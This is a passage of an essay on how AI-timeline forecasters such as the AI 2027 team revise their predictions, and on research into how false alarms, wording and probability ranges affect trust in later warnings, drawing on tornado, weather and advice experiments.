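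Most of Kokotajlo's reasons for bringing his date forward were measurements. METR had improved its test, new models had done well on it, and he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at 4 months each, this judgement alone brought his date forward by about six months. It may be a good judgement, but it is much harder to check than a test score.

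The August update added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2x and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. He assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. This is close to his estimate from the time horizon, but he chose the inputs to both.

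In the same update, the team admitted that it had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for delays such as government intervention. Its notes had implied that they did, but some members had been assuming there would be no such delays. From August on, all the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not quite comparable with earlier ones.

The biggest change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

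Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update's full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

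The team also reported how badly its own model had done. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, about as bad as the score for Simon's chess prediction. The August grading, which gave the story as a whole a multiplier of 75%, did not indicate this speedup either. AI's effect on research was then further behind the story than any other measure except public interest in AI, but by November the team thought it was ahead.

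METR's figures are uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), when METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, it got values from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9. The 80% is a guess, as METR itself says. The public version of the report also leaves out the evidence that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change. If the true pace were 1.3 and the share still 80%, AI would be progressing only 1.24 times as fast.

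Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the forecast dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He complained that people were correcting for their earlier failure to update, since the AI companies had been reporting faster progress for months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

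### How to revise a prediction

The team's good and bad moments suggest a procedure:

1. State the old claim, with its original wording, date and probability. The team's list of past medians does this very well, but it came nine months late.
2. Grade the claim before giving a new one, and keep the same set of predictions each time. If the set has to change, calculate the grade both ways.
3. Explain what changed. New measurements, corrected mistakes and changes of judgement are different reasons, and readers should be able to tell which one moved the date.
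4. Announce the new claim as prominently as the old one.

The team has been weakest on the last step. *AI 2027* had a memorable title, a popular podcast interview, and a website that nearly a million people visited in its first few weeks. According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, the post that introduced the slower model in December 2025 was called "AI Futures Model: Dec 2025 Update", with a subtitle about how much the model had improved. The April 2026 post had an equally plain title but a livelier subtitle, and the November post had a dramatic title. Both brought the dates closer. I doubt that the difference was deliberate, but someone who followed only the headlines would have learned about the delay from Marcus.

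A forecaster's date can also move later when she has not changed her mind. The invented researcher from the power-grid example first gave a median of mid-2030, with a 30% probability of an accident by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without one, the halfway point of the remaining 70% is the end of 2032. Her median has moved two and a half years later only because no accident has happened yet. If she explains this when she announces the new date, her critics will find it harder to present the change as a retreat.

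Listeners can check whether a speaker's revisions all go the same way. If the date slips by a year every year, as Musk's did for a decade, a listener can predict the next slip and should add it in advance. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in 2025 and early 2026 and has since moved earlier, so adding a fixed delay would not have improved his forecast. But his revisions are large enough that it would be unwise to plan around any one of his dates as if it were accurate to within a year.

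### Tetlock's list of defences

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, tracked political experts' predictions for about two decades and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Many of the experts whose predictions failed did not accept that they had been wrong. Tetlock catalogued their defences, which included these:

- The prediction was almost right, and the event nearly happened.
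- Only the timing was off.
- The conditions for the prediction were never met.
- Something from outside, which nobody could have foreseen, got in the way.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.

Any of these defenses can be true. Hinton's claim that he was wrong on timing but not direction was partly true. But a speaker gives up nothing by making them and can use them after almost any failed prediction.

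The pace multiplier is a version of the claim that "only the timing was off", which a forecaster can repeat every year if they never say by how much. But Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a number. When they wrote that progress was at 65% of the story's pace, they committed themselves to a take-off that starts by a certain date, which readers can also check.

The team can still use at least one of the other defences. Its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if companies slow down a little in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the team could reply that this condition was not met. It could rule out that reply by saying now what would count as a deliberate slowdown. Lifland comes close to the "right mistake" defence when he says that *AI 2027* moved many people's views in the right direction, though he also lists what the team got wrong.

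### A record of 69 forecasts

*AI 2027* is a single scenario, and many of its predictions will be right or wrong together. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, instead makes a short list of predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. This has produced 69 graded forecasts.

The best thing about this method is its schedule, which requires the forecasters to grade every prediction a year later, so neither they nor their critics can pick a flattering or damaging sample. If the 69 forecasts are independent, a reader can also estimate the success rate to within about 12 percentage points.

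But the authors choose the questions and grade the results themselves, and they could raise their score by predicting easy things. They also give no probabilities for their predictions, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score or judge calibration. A 50% success rate would be poor for forecasts made with 90% confidence and very good for long shots.

### What the episode cost the authors, and what they gained

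The clearest damage was with Krishnan, if Marcus describes his reaction fairly. Krishnan, a White House adviser, apparently felt misled, and he was the kind of reader the authors most wanted to reach. Nobody can tell how much influence they lost, because he might have ignored the scenario's advice anyway. The authors also had to spend time correcting newspapers, and critics could easily say they had postponed the apocalypse.

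*AI 2027* gained a great deal of attention. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive, even from some people who disagreed. He thinks people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* have a clearer picture of the danger than they would have had otherwise. He was disappointed that few people built on the work, because the team had hoped others would write rival scenarios and got few good ones.

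Kokotajlo still has access to politicians. On September 30, 2026, ten months after Marcus declared the scenario postponed, he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. One invitation is weak evidence that senators trust his dates, and nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after the revisions. But the invitation suggests that publicly moving a forecast by two years, with reasons, need not end a forecaster's influence.

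The team has more at stake on 2027 now than when it chose the title. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If a 20% warning didn't come true, it would lower the trust of the listener in the earlier Bayes example from 50% to about 45%. The team now says that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027. If "likely" means 60%, and 2027 ends with neither a superhuman AI researcher nor a deliberate slowdown, the same listener's trust should fall from 50% to about 29%.

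## What false alarms do to later warnings

A listener who has lost some trust in a speaker may still act on the speaker's next warning, and if the danger is real, acting matters more than trust. Researchers have mostly studied this with weather warnings, because forecasters issue many and soon learn which were false.

### When a warning is worth heeding

Suppose that responding to a warning costs C, and prevents a loss of L if the danger is real. If the chance of the danger is p, people who ignore the warning lose pL on average, while people who respond always pay C. Responding is therefore worthwhile when pL is larger than C:

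p > C / L

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply this cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. They assume that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. C is then $60 and L is $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he shouted only when the chance was just above 10%, about nine in ten of his warnings would be false alarms, and the villagers should still come every time, though in the fable they give up after two or three.

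Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, uses a more extreme ratio on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm, it is worth up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. The villagers respond 100 times at a cost of 1 each and save a flock worth 100, so they break even. (This assumes that responding saves the whole flock. If it saves only half, they can afford 49 false alarms.)

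Grace wrote about false alarms because several people had asked her whether AI safety advocates "cried wolf" about an earlier GPT model. She thinks she probably answered that she wasn't aware of anyone who had. She now considers that a bad answer, because it implies that even one false alarm would be shameful. People who fear that shame may keep quiet about a real risk and save their one warning for a danger nobody can deny.

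### When each false alarm weakens the next warning

Grace's figure of 99 depends on the villagers responding to the hundredth warning as readily as to the first. If each false alarm instead makes them 5% less likely to respond to the next warning, the chance falls from 100% to 95%, then to about 90%, and so on. (5% is roughly how much trust the listener in the earlier Bayes example should lose after one failed 10% warning.) After 34 false alarms, the villagers have lost about 16.5 by responding. They now have a 17% chance of responding to a real wolf, so a warning of one would save them about 17.3 on average. After one more false alarm, they will have lost more by responding than a warning of a real wolf can be expected to save them.

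| Drop in response after each false alarm | False alarms the villagers can afford for each attack | False alarms that make them less than 50% likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | No number does |
| 1% | 68 | 69 |
| 5% | 34 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 7 |
| 20% | 13 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |

The middle column uses a low standard, because it only compares the boy's warnings with no warnings at all. With a 20% drop, his warnings still meet that standard after 13 false alarms, mainly because the villagers have stopped turning out for them. By then they would almost certainly lose the flock. The last column is more useful to someone who needs people to respond.

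The boy should also become choosier about when to shout. Suppose the drop is 5% and he will have to warn of one real attack later. With a false alarm, the villagers now lose 1 in work and about 5 through a weaker response to that attack. He should then shout only if the chance of a wolf is above about 5.7%, compared with 1% if the villagers never tire. His threshold is much higher, but he should still shout in some cases where there is probably no wolf.

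In Roulston and Smith's model, people's response to warnings depends on how readily the forecaster issues them. If the loss is 100 times the cost of protecting against it, forecasts of every probability are about equally common, and listeners are fairly tolerant of false alarms, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning is about 30%. By their formula, raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increases the share of warnings that people heed from 40% to 79% and cuts expected costs by more than half.

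For rare events and very intolerant listeners, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. These listeners respond only to warnings that are almost certain, and forecasters can hardly ever be that certain about a rare event. This case is probably closer to that of AI disasters. But Roulston and Smith chose their formula for how people respond because it was simple, and they admit that the real relationship is "poorly understood".

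### Salted roads and lost tokens

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested how people respond to false alarms in a game about icy roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 354 psychology students played the role of a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice, with a chance to win prize money. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and the company paid a $5,000 penalty if unsalted roads froze, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students got advice from a computer on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm.

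At the normal setting, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, or 64%. Students who got 38 false alarms out of 56, or 68%, trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and earned less. Following all 56 recommendations would have cost $56,000 but avoided $90,000 in penalties, so students who stopped following the advice lost money by doing so.

Lowering the false alarm rate slightly below normal made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality. A very low false alarm rate made decisions worse, probably because advice that avoids nearly all false alarms also misses some nights that freeze. Including the probability of freezing in the forecast helped the students more than reducing false alarms did. So a forecaster who wants people to listen may gain more by giving probabilities than by warning less often.

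In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) used a game that didn't involve weather to measure the decline. In each of 100 rounds, students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking the loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some got only advice on what to do, and some got both. The researchers counted how many wrong forecasts each player had seen so far, including those that had missed a loss.

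Each wrong forecast lowered the odds that players would follow the next call to abandon their usual choice. The odds fell by about 9% for players who got only advice and by about 5% for those who saw a probability. After ten wrong forecasts, a player who started out 90% likely to follow such a call would be 78% likely to do so with advice alone and 84% likely with a probability. If Grace's villagers behaved like this, they could tolerate about 35 false alarms with advice alone and about 50 with probabilities. Telling players how the researchers had worked out the advice did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

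These experiments are good evidence that false alarms can cause people to stop heeding warnings, because the researchers controlled how many false alarms each participant saw. They are weaker evidence about how much this matters outside a laboratory, where people have more at stake than tokens and can check for danger themselves.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good real-world test of the effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the local false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The comparison adjusted for the tornadoes' strength and how much notice people had.

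False alarms matter a great deal if they caused those deaths, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on what the victims did when they heard the warning. The areas may also differ in ways the comparison did not capture, such as how many people have a basement to shelter in.

The National Weather Service has since raised its threshold for tornado warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, this reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms despite the risks.

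Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to study how trust might link false alarms to people's responses to later warnings. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would take cover in a hypothetical tornado. Their perceptions of the system's accuracy partly reflected its actual local record, but also their knowledge and background. These results fit the common view that false alarms weaken responses to later warnings, though what people say they would do may differ from what they do in a real tornado.

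For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 to ask what they actually did. They called within about a month of each event so that people would still remember. In counties where the false alarm rate was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

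People had little idea how many false alarms they were getting. Asked how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. After allowing for other factors, the actual rate did not predict people's estimates of it, and those estimates did not predict what they did. People may have picked up a habit of ignoring warnings without being able to say why, or the counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge caution because only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and most had just lived through a real tornado, which may have made them forget the false alarms.

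*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), by contrast, found that the actual false alarm rate for local tornado warnings did not predict whether people had taken action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. The paper used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, they guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the real figure was about 87%.

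Lim and colleagues also asked how people react to a false alarm. While 58% said it made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, 38% said they would second-guess it. The most common change in how they felt was relief. The researchers concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown, and that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it.

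### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from what each group of researchers measured:

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Effect of more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Rate set by the researchers | Choices in a game | Less response at a higher rate, but no clear gain from a slightly lower one |
| Bolton and Katok | Wrong forecasts the player had seen | Choices in a game | Less response |
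| Simmons and Sutter | Real local rate | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impression of accuracy | What people say they would do | Less trust and less response |
| Trainor and colleagues | Real county rate | What people did in the past month | Less response |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's impression of the rate | What people did in the past month | No clear effect |
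| Lim and colleagues | Real county rate | What people remember doing | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | People's impression of the rate | What people remember doing | Slightly more response |

People's impressions of false alarm rates were almost unrelated to the real rates, so we can learn little about one by studying the other. The oddest result is that people who notice more false alarms take more action, but this may be because taking action makes them notice false alarms. Someone who took their children to the basement unnecessarily will remember the false alarm, while a neighbour who ignored the siren may soon forget it.

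Lim and colleagues were also less likely to detect an effect of the actual false alarm rate. About 30% of the people they surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm, and the average false alarm rate was 87%. If most of the damage to trust happens at much lower rates, their survey would not detect it. They also relied on people's memories of tornadoes that could have happened much more than a month earlier.

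People use "false alarm" for different kinds of warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not work out, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them said that forecasters had lied. Mackie (2023) adds in the University College London briefing note *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Yet the National Weather Service had no official way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why.

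People may also stop responding to warnings without losing any trust in the forecaster. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) discusses evidence that people judge a rare event to be less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they are told the odds. After ten quiet nights, they may still believe the forecaster but think that tornadoes are rare. Many people also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms. In 2008, 40% of residents disobeyed orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike, although officials had warned of "certain death".

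The effect of false alarms also depends on the type of danger. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded message announced that the dam had failed, and residents fled in their cars before they learned that a crew had set off the alarm by accident. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. When the siren sounded, the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait and check before leaving, though she knew this was probably a mistake.

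But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared. Reactions to Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 were just as divided. At least one person said he could never trust the emergency agency again, and others said they would be readier next time.

### How far this carries over to AI

False alarms about AI probably also make some people less willing to act on later warnings, but weather studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect. LeClerc and Joslyn's students saw dozens of false alarms, and Bolton and Katok's saw about 30 wrong forecasts in under an hour, but nobody has heard dozens of AI warnings with specific dates fail. The laboratory evidence suggests that one or two failures should do little harm, especially if the speaker explains them. However, audiences may not count failures the way a researcher would. People in tornado-prone areas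 greatly underestimate how many false alarms they have had, while critics of AI warnings often count precautions such as the GPT-2 decision as failed predictions.

AI warners also have few successes to offset their failures. People who live with tornadoes see that some warnings are real, and an occasional accurate one can restore a lot of trust, as in the earlier Bayes example. Nobody can point to a previous loss of control over advanced AI on the scale that the warnings describe. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the four surveys, told Nautilus that people's reactions to tornado warnings may be a bad guide to how they would react to an unprecedented dam breach. Carnation looks like the closer comparison, and its residents did stop turning up. But Carnation's alarms came from faulty equipment and careless work, whereas most AI warnings are honest judgements, although listeners who think the AI warnings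 are advertising may not see that difference.

Feedback on AI warnings is slow. A tornado warning is usually over within the hour, and everyone nearby can see what happened. When a warning covers the next ten years, people may forget what the speaker said, and opponents may declare it false early, as Marcus did with *AI 2027* more than a year before 2027 began. By the time the date arrives, AI systems and their safeguards may have changed so much that people cannot agree whether the warning was a mistake or a success.

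Tornado warnings in the United States come from a single agency, which bears the consequences if people stop listening. Warnings about AI come from many people who share an audience, so one person's false alarm can weaken the response to everyone else's warnings. Suppose ten boys guard the flock in the earlier example, where each false alarm reduces the response to the next warning by 5%. If each boy counts only a tenth of the later damage, he will shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above about 1.5%, though the village would be better off if he waited until it reached 5.7%. A careful AI researcher can't fix this alone, because other people's false alarms will still make the audience less responsive.

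Some of the competing speakers say there is no danger, and they can also be wrong. In an online experiment that Katharina Hembach-Stunden described to Nautilus, players used forecasts over ten seasons to decide how much protection to buy against extreme weather. Players bought less when forecasts gave many false alarms, and more when forecasts often missed extreme weather. In the second case they bought more even when the forecast was "safe", because they had stopped believing it. The public might likewise stop trusting people who downplay AI, but sceptics seem to have suffered little for their misses so far. The players lost points when a forecast of safety was wrong, while hardly anyone lost anything when AI got better at mathematics much sooner than researchers expected.

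The cost-loss rule itself carries over, as long as the speaker says what people should do. Suppose the power-grid accident that the invented researcher fears would cost $100 billion. A backup system that costs $1 billion and prevents half of the damage is worth buying if the chance of an accident is above 2%. Banning AI from grid control might cost $40 billion and prevent 80% of the damage, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. The researcher gives a 30% chance by the end of 2028, so on that timescale her warning justifies the backup system but not the ban. Critics who call for proof before anyone buys a backup and advocates who treat any serious risk as a reason for a ban both ignore the cost of the response.

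The rule is much less useful for warnings of extinction. If the loss is practically unlimited, C / L is close to zero for almost any precaution, so under the rule people should act on nearly every warning, however weak the evidence. They can't do that, because the warnings conflict. One person says that companies must slow down to avoid losing control of AI, and another says that they must hurry so that a hostile government does not reach the same capabilities first. To choose between these warnings, people need probabilities that they have some reason to believe.

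Grace proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them. She accepts that without scores, a careless alarmist could always excuse false alarms by saying they had given them low probabilities. Scoring would work best on smaller, more frequent events, such as security incidents or test results, but skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting whether AI will escape human control.

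Giving a probability helped in the road-salting and token games. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people trusted tornado warnings more when the warnings included a probability. But in all these cases the odds came from a forecasting system or the rules of a game, whereas an AI researcher's estimate of 10% is usually a personal judgement. Listeners may also ignore the number. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers come running, find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong.

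## Choosing between words, numbers and ranges

In psychology experiments, speakers who gave forecasts in numbers were mostly judged at least as credible as those who used words, including after the forecast turned out wrong. But the best-known experiments are about events that happen after an expert has called them unlikely, while people who warn about AI usually worry about the opposite error, a false alarm.

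There is also fairly little evidence on how best to communicate uncertainty. When the European Food Safety Authority wanted rules for its own announcements, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) found in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that the research gave no clear answer.

### Confident advisers

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) used a guessing game to test whether advisers benefit from sounding confident. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, they got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and they could then change their answer. More accurate answers raised their chance of winning $100.

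Some advisers said they were about 95% sure and others about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. At the end they rated how competent, trustworthy and reliable the adviser was. A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, gave one group the same kind of free feedback:

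| Adviser | Credibility in the first study | Credibility in the second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unconfident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unconfident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

When people could see the errors, confidence lowered a wrong adviser's score by about 0.6 points. It raised a right adviser's score by 0.33 points in the first study and 0.14 in the second, though the second increase could be due to chance.

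The other two groups in the second study had a harder time checking whether advisers were right. One group got no feedback, and its members moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer but only 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Members of the other group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect answer earned two. They moved 77% of the way towards confident advisers and 54% towards unconfident ones. Whether the adviser was right did not significantly change this pattern in either group.

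People also checked confident advisers less often, buying feedback on them an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times for unconfident advisers. Among people who bought feedback, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they followed the advice, although these people may have been more careful to begin with.

A prediction about AI is like the game without feedback until its date arrives. After that, people can check it, but this takes work. An overconfident speaker with a ten-year prediction can therefore expect ten years of extra influence before any penalty. The penalty may also be smaller than in the game, where the bad advisers were wrong five times in a row within minutes. But only one person, such as a journalist or a blogger, has to check the prediction and publish the result for everyone else to get the feedback.

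### When the unlikely happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, ran three experiments on experts whose forecasts seem to fail. In the first, 291 people read about a volcanologist who was estimating whether lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Each person saw one of four wordings:

- "unlikely"
- "20% likelihood"
- "unlikely (20% likelihood)"
- "20% likelihood (unlikely)"

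They rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

The expert lost credibility with every wording, least with "20%" alone and most with "unlikely" alone. The wording explained about 8% of the variation in lost credibility and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been (both figures are partial eta squared, a measure of effect size). Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" did significantly worse than giving the number alone, so a percentage doesn't fully make up for using the word.

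All four forecasts were equally good, but people often hear "unlikely" as "won't happen". In related experiments, researchers showed people a chart of how far past floods had reached and asked them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". People tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart.

The second experiment, with 243 people, used flood and forest fire scenarios and added a range, "10–30% likelihood". "Unlikely" again did the most damage, and the range did no better or worse than "20%". The third experiment compared "20%", "10–30%" and "15–25%" among 246 people and found no significant differences. People who were worse with numbers judged the expert more harshly in the third experiment, but this result needs repeating because nearly everyone was fairly good with numbers.

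Wording made no significant difference to whether people said they would evacuate a city near the volcano, and little difference to how much they said they would pay for home insurance. Choosing numbers may therefore protect a speaker's reputation without making anyone better prepared.

Ranges did better in an earlier experiment. According to Jenkins and colleagues, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) asked people to judge forecasts of a terrorist attack after events had gone against them. Forecasters who gave a range of probabilities seemed more credible, and got less blame, than those who gave a single percentage. People may think nobody can honestly put one figure on terrorism, but the range did no better for the fire, which Jenkins and colleagues had chosen because people thought it much less predictable than the flood. Ranges probably do no harm, and they may help with some subjects.

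### Why "unlikely" does so badly

These results may have occurred because people simply like numbers, or because they react to which way the forecast pointed. Psychologists use the term "directionality" for whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or to its not happening. "Possible" and "a chance" point towards the event, while "unlikely" and "doubtful" point away from it.

The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all of the people who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said she should try it, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people take both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30% to 35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

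Jenkins and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because the unlikely event always happened in their experiments. Two later experiments, with 258 and 601 Americans and Canadians, also covered the other cases. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser either called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a probability, which was about 20% or 70% in the first experiment and 25% or 75% in the second. Participants then imagined following the advice, learned what the stock had done, and rated the forecast's accuracy, the adviser's share of the credit or blame, and their trust in the adviser.

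| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | Which wording left the adviser more credible | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20% to 25% | Rose | The number | 0.96, then 0.80 |
| "Unlikely", or 20% to 25% | Fell | The word | 0.80, then 0.46 |
| "Likely", or 70% to 75% | Rose | No clear difference | |
| "Likely", or 70% to 75% | Fell | No clear difference | |

The last column gives the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, first for the smaller experiment and then for the larger. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

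Numbers did better than words only when a low forecast seemed to fail, and did worse when it seemed to succeed, so a simple preference for numbers doesn't explain the results. This pattern fits directionality. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser looks foolish if the stock rises and wise if it falls. "25%" is much less clear as advice, so the adviser gets less blame or credit. "Likely" and "75%" both sound like advice to buy.

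People in the larger experiment took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance, on average. By that reading, the adviser who called a rise "unlikely" had given it a higher probability than the adviser who said "25%", and should have looked better when the stock rose, but instead looked worse. Once the researchers controlled for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had worked out, the accuracy of the probability had almost no connection with credibility.

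The first row of the table matters most to sceptics. A sceptic who says AI is unlikely to do something loses more credibility if AI then does it than one who says the chance is 20%.

The table only partly covers advocates who warn of a disaster. A warning of a 20% chance followed by no disaster belongs in the second row, where "unlikely" did better than the number. But people who are trying to raise an alarm usually talk about "a real risk" or "a serious chance" instead. These phrases point towards the disaster, and none of these experiments tested such phrases at low probabilities. If directionality is the right explanation, they should look worse than a low number when nothing happens, because the number points less clearly either way. That prediction is untested, and listeners may react differently to a false alarm about a catastrophe than to a bad stock tip, perhaps with relief.

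### Two kinds of range

Jenkins and colleagues tested a probability range, "10–30%", and the terrorism experiment also used one. Events can plainly contradict an outcome range such as "between 2028 and 2035", but no single outcome can contradict "10–30%".

According to Teigen, people count any result inside a predicted range as correctly predicted, even one exactly on the edge, but their ratings drop sharply for results just outside it. The confidence attached to the range doesn't affect these ratings. Suppose the invented researcher from the power-grid example predicts an accident "between 2028 and 2035" with 70% confidence. People will say she was right if it happens in January 2028 but wrong if it happens a month earlier, and few will care about the 70%.

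She could start the range in 2027, which would raise her chance of being right to 80%. But people tend to take a narrow range as a sign of knowledge, so they might find her somewhat less credible at first if she gives the wider one.

Ranges seem to do little harm before anyone knows the outcome. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Another group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

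| Added to the 17% figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the people who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| "Some uncertainty" | −0.26 | −0.12 |

These changes are on a seven-point scale, so even the largest is small. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week, with or without an outcome range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or the forecasters. The vague statement again reduced trust in the number, but this time not in its source.

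So a speaker who has doubts should say how large they are. "I could be wrong" seems to be the worst way to express doubt, because the speaker admits it without telling the listener how much there is. However, none of these researchers tested a range of dates for a disaster, and a weekly death count from epidemiologists is very different from one person's guess about when AI will become dangerous.

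### What a near date buys

A speaker may also be tempted to name the earliest date they can defend, believing that people respond to danger when it is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in a survey of 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group saw no date.

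According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. As a group, people who read any of the three forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than people who read none, but they were no more supportive of any of the policies.

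UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that 2060 was the only date that produced a statistically significant increase in worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable. The result doesn't show that distant dates raise worry more, because one small effect can pass a significance test while another of nearly the same size just misses it.

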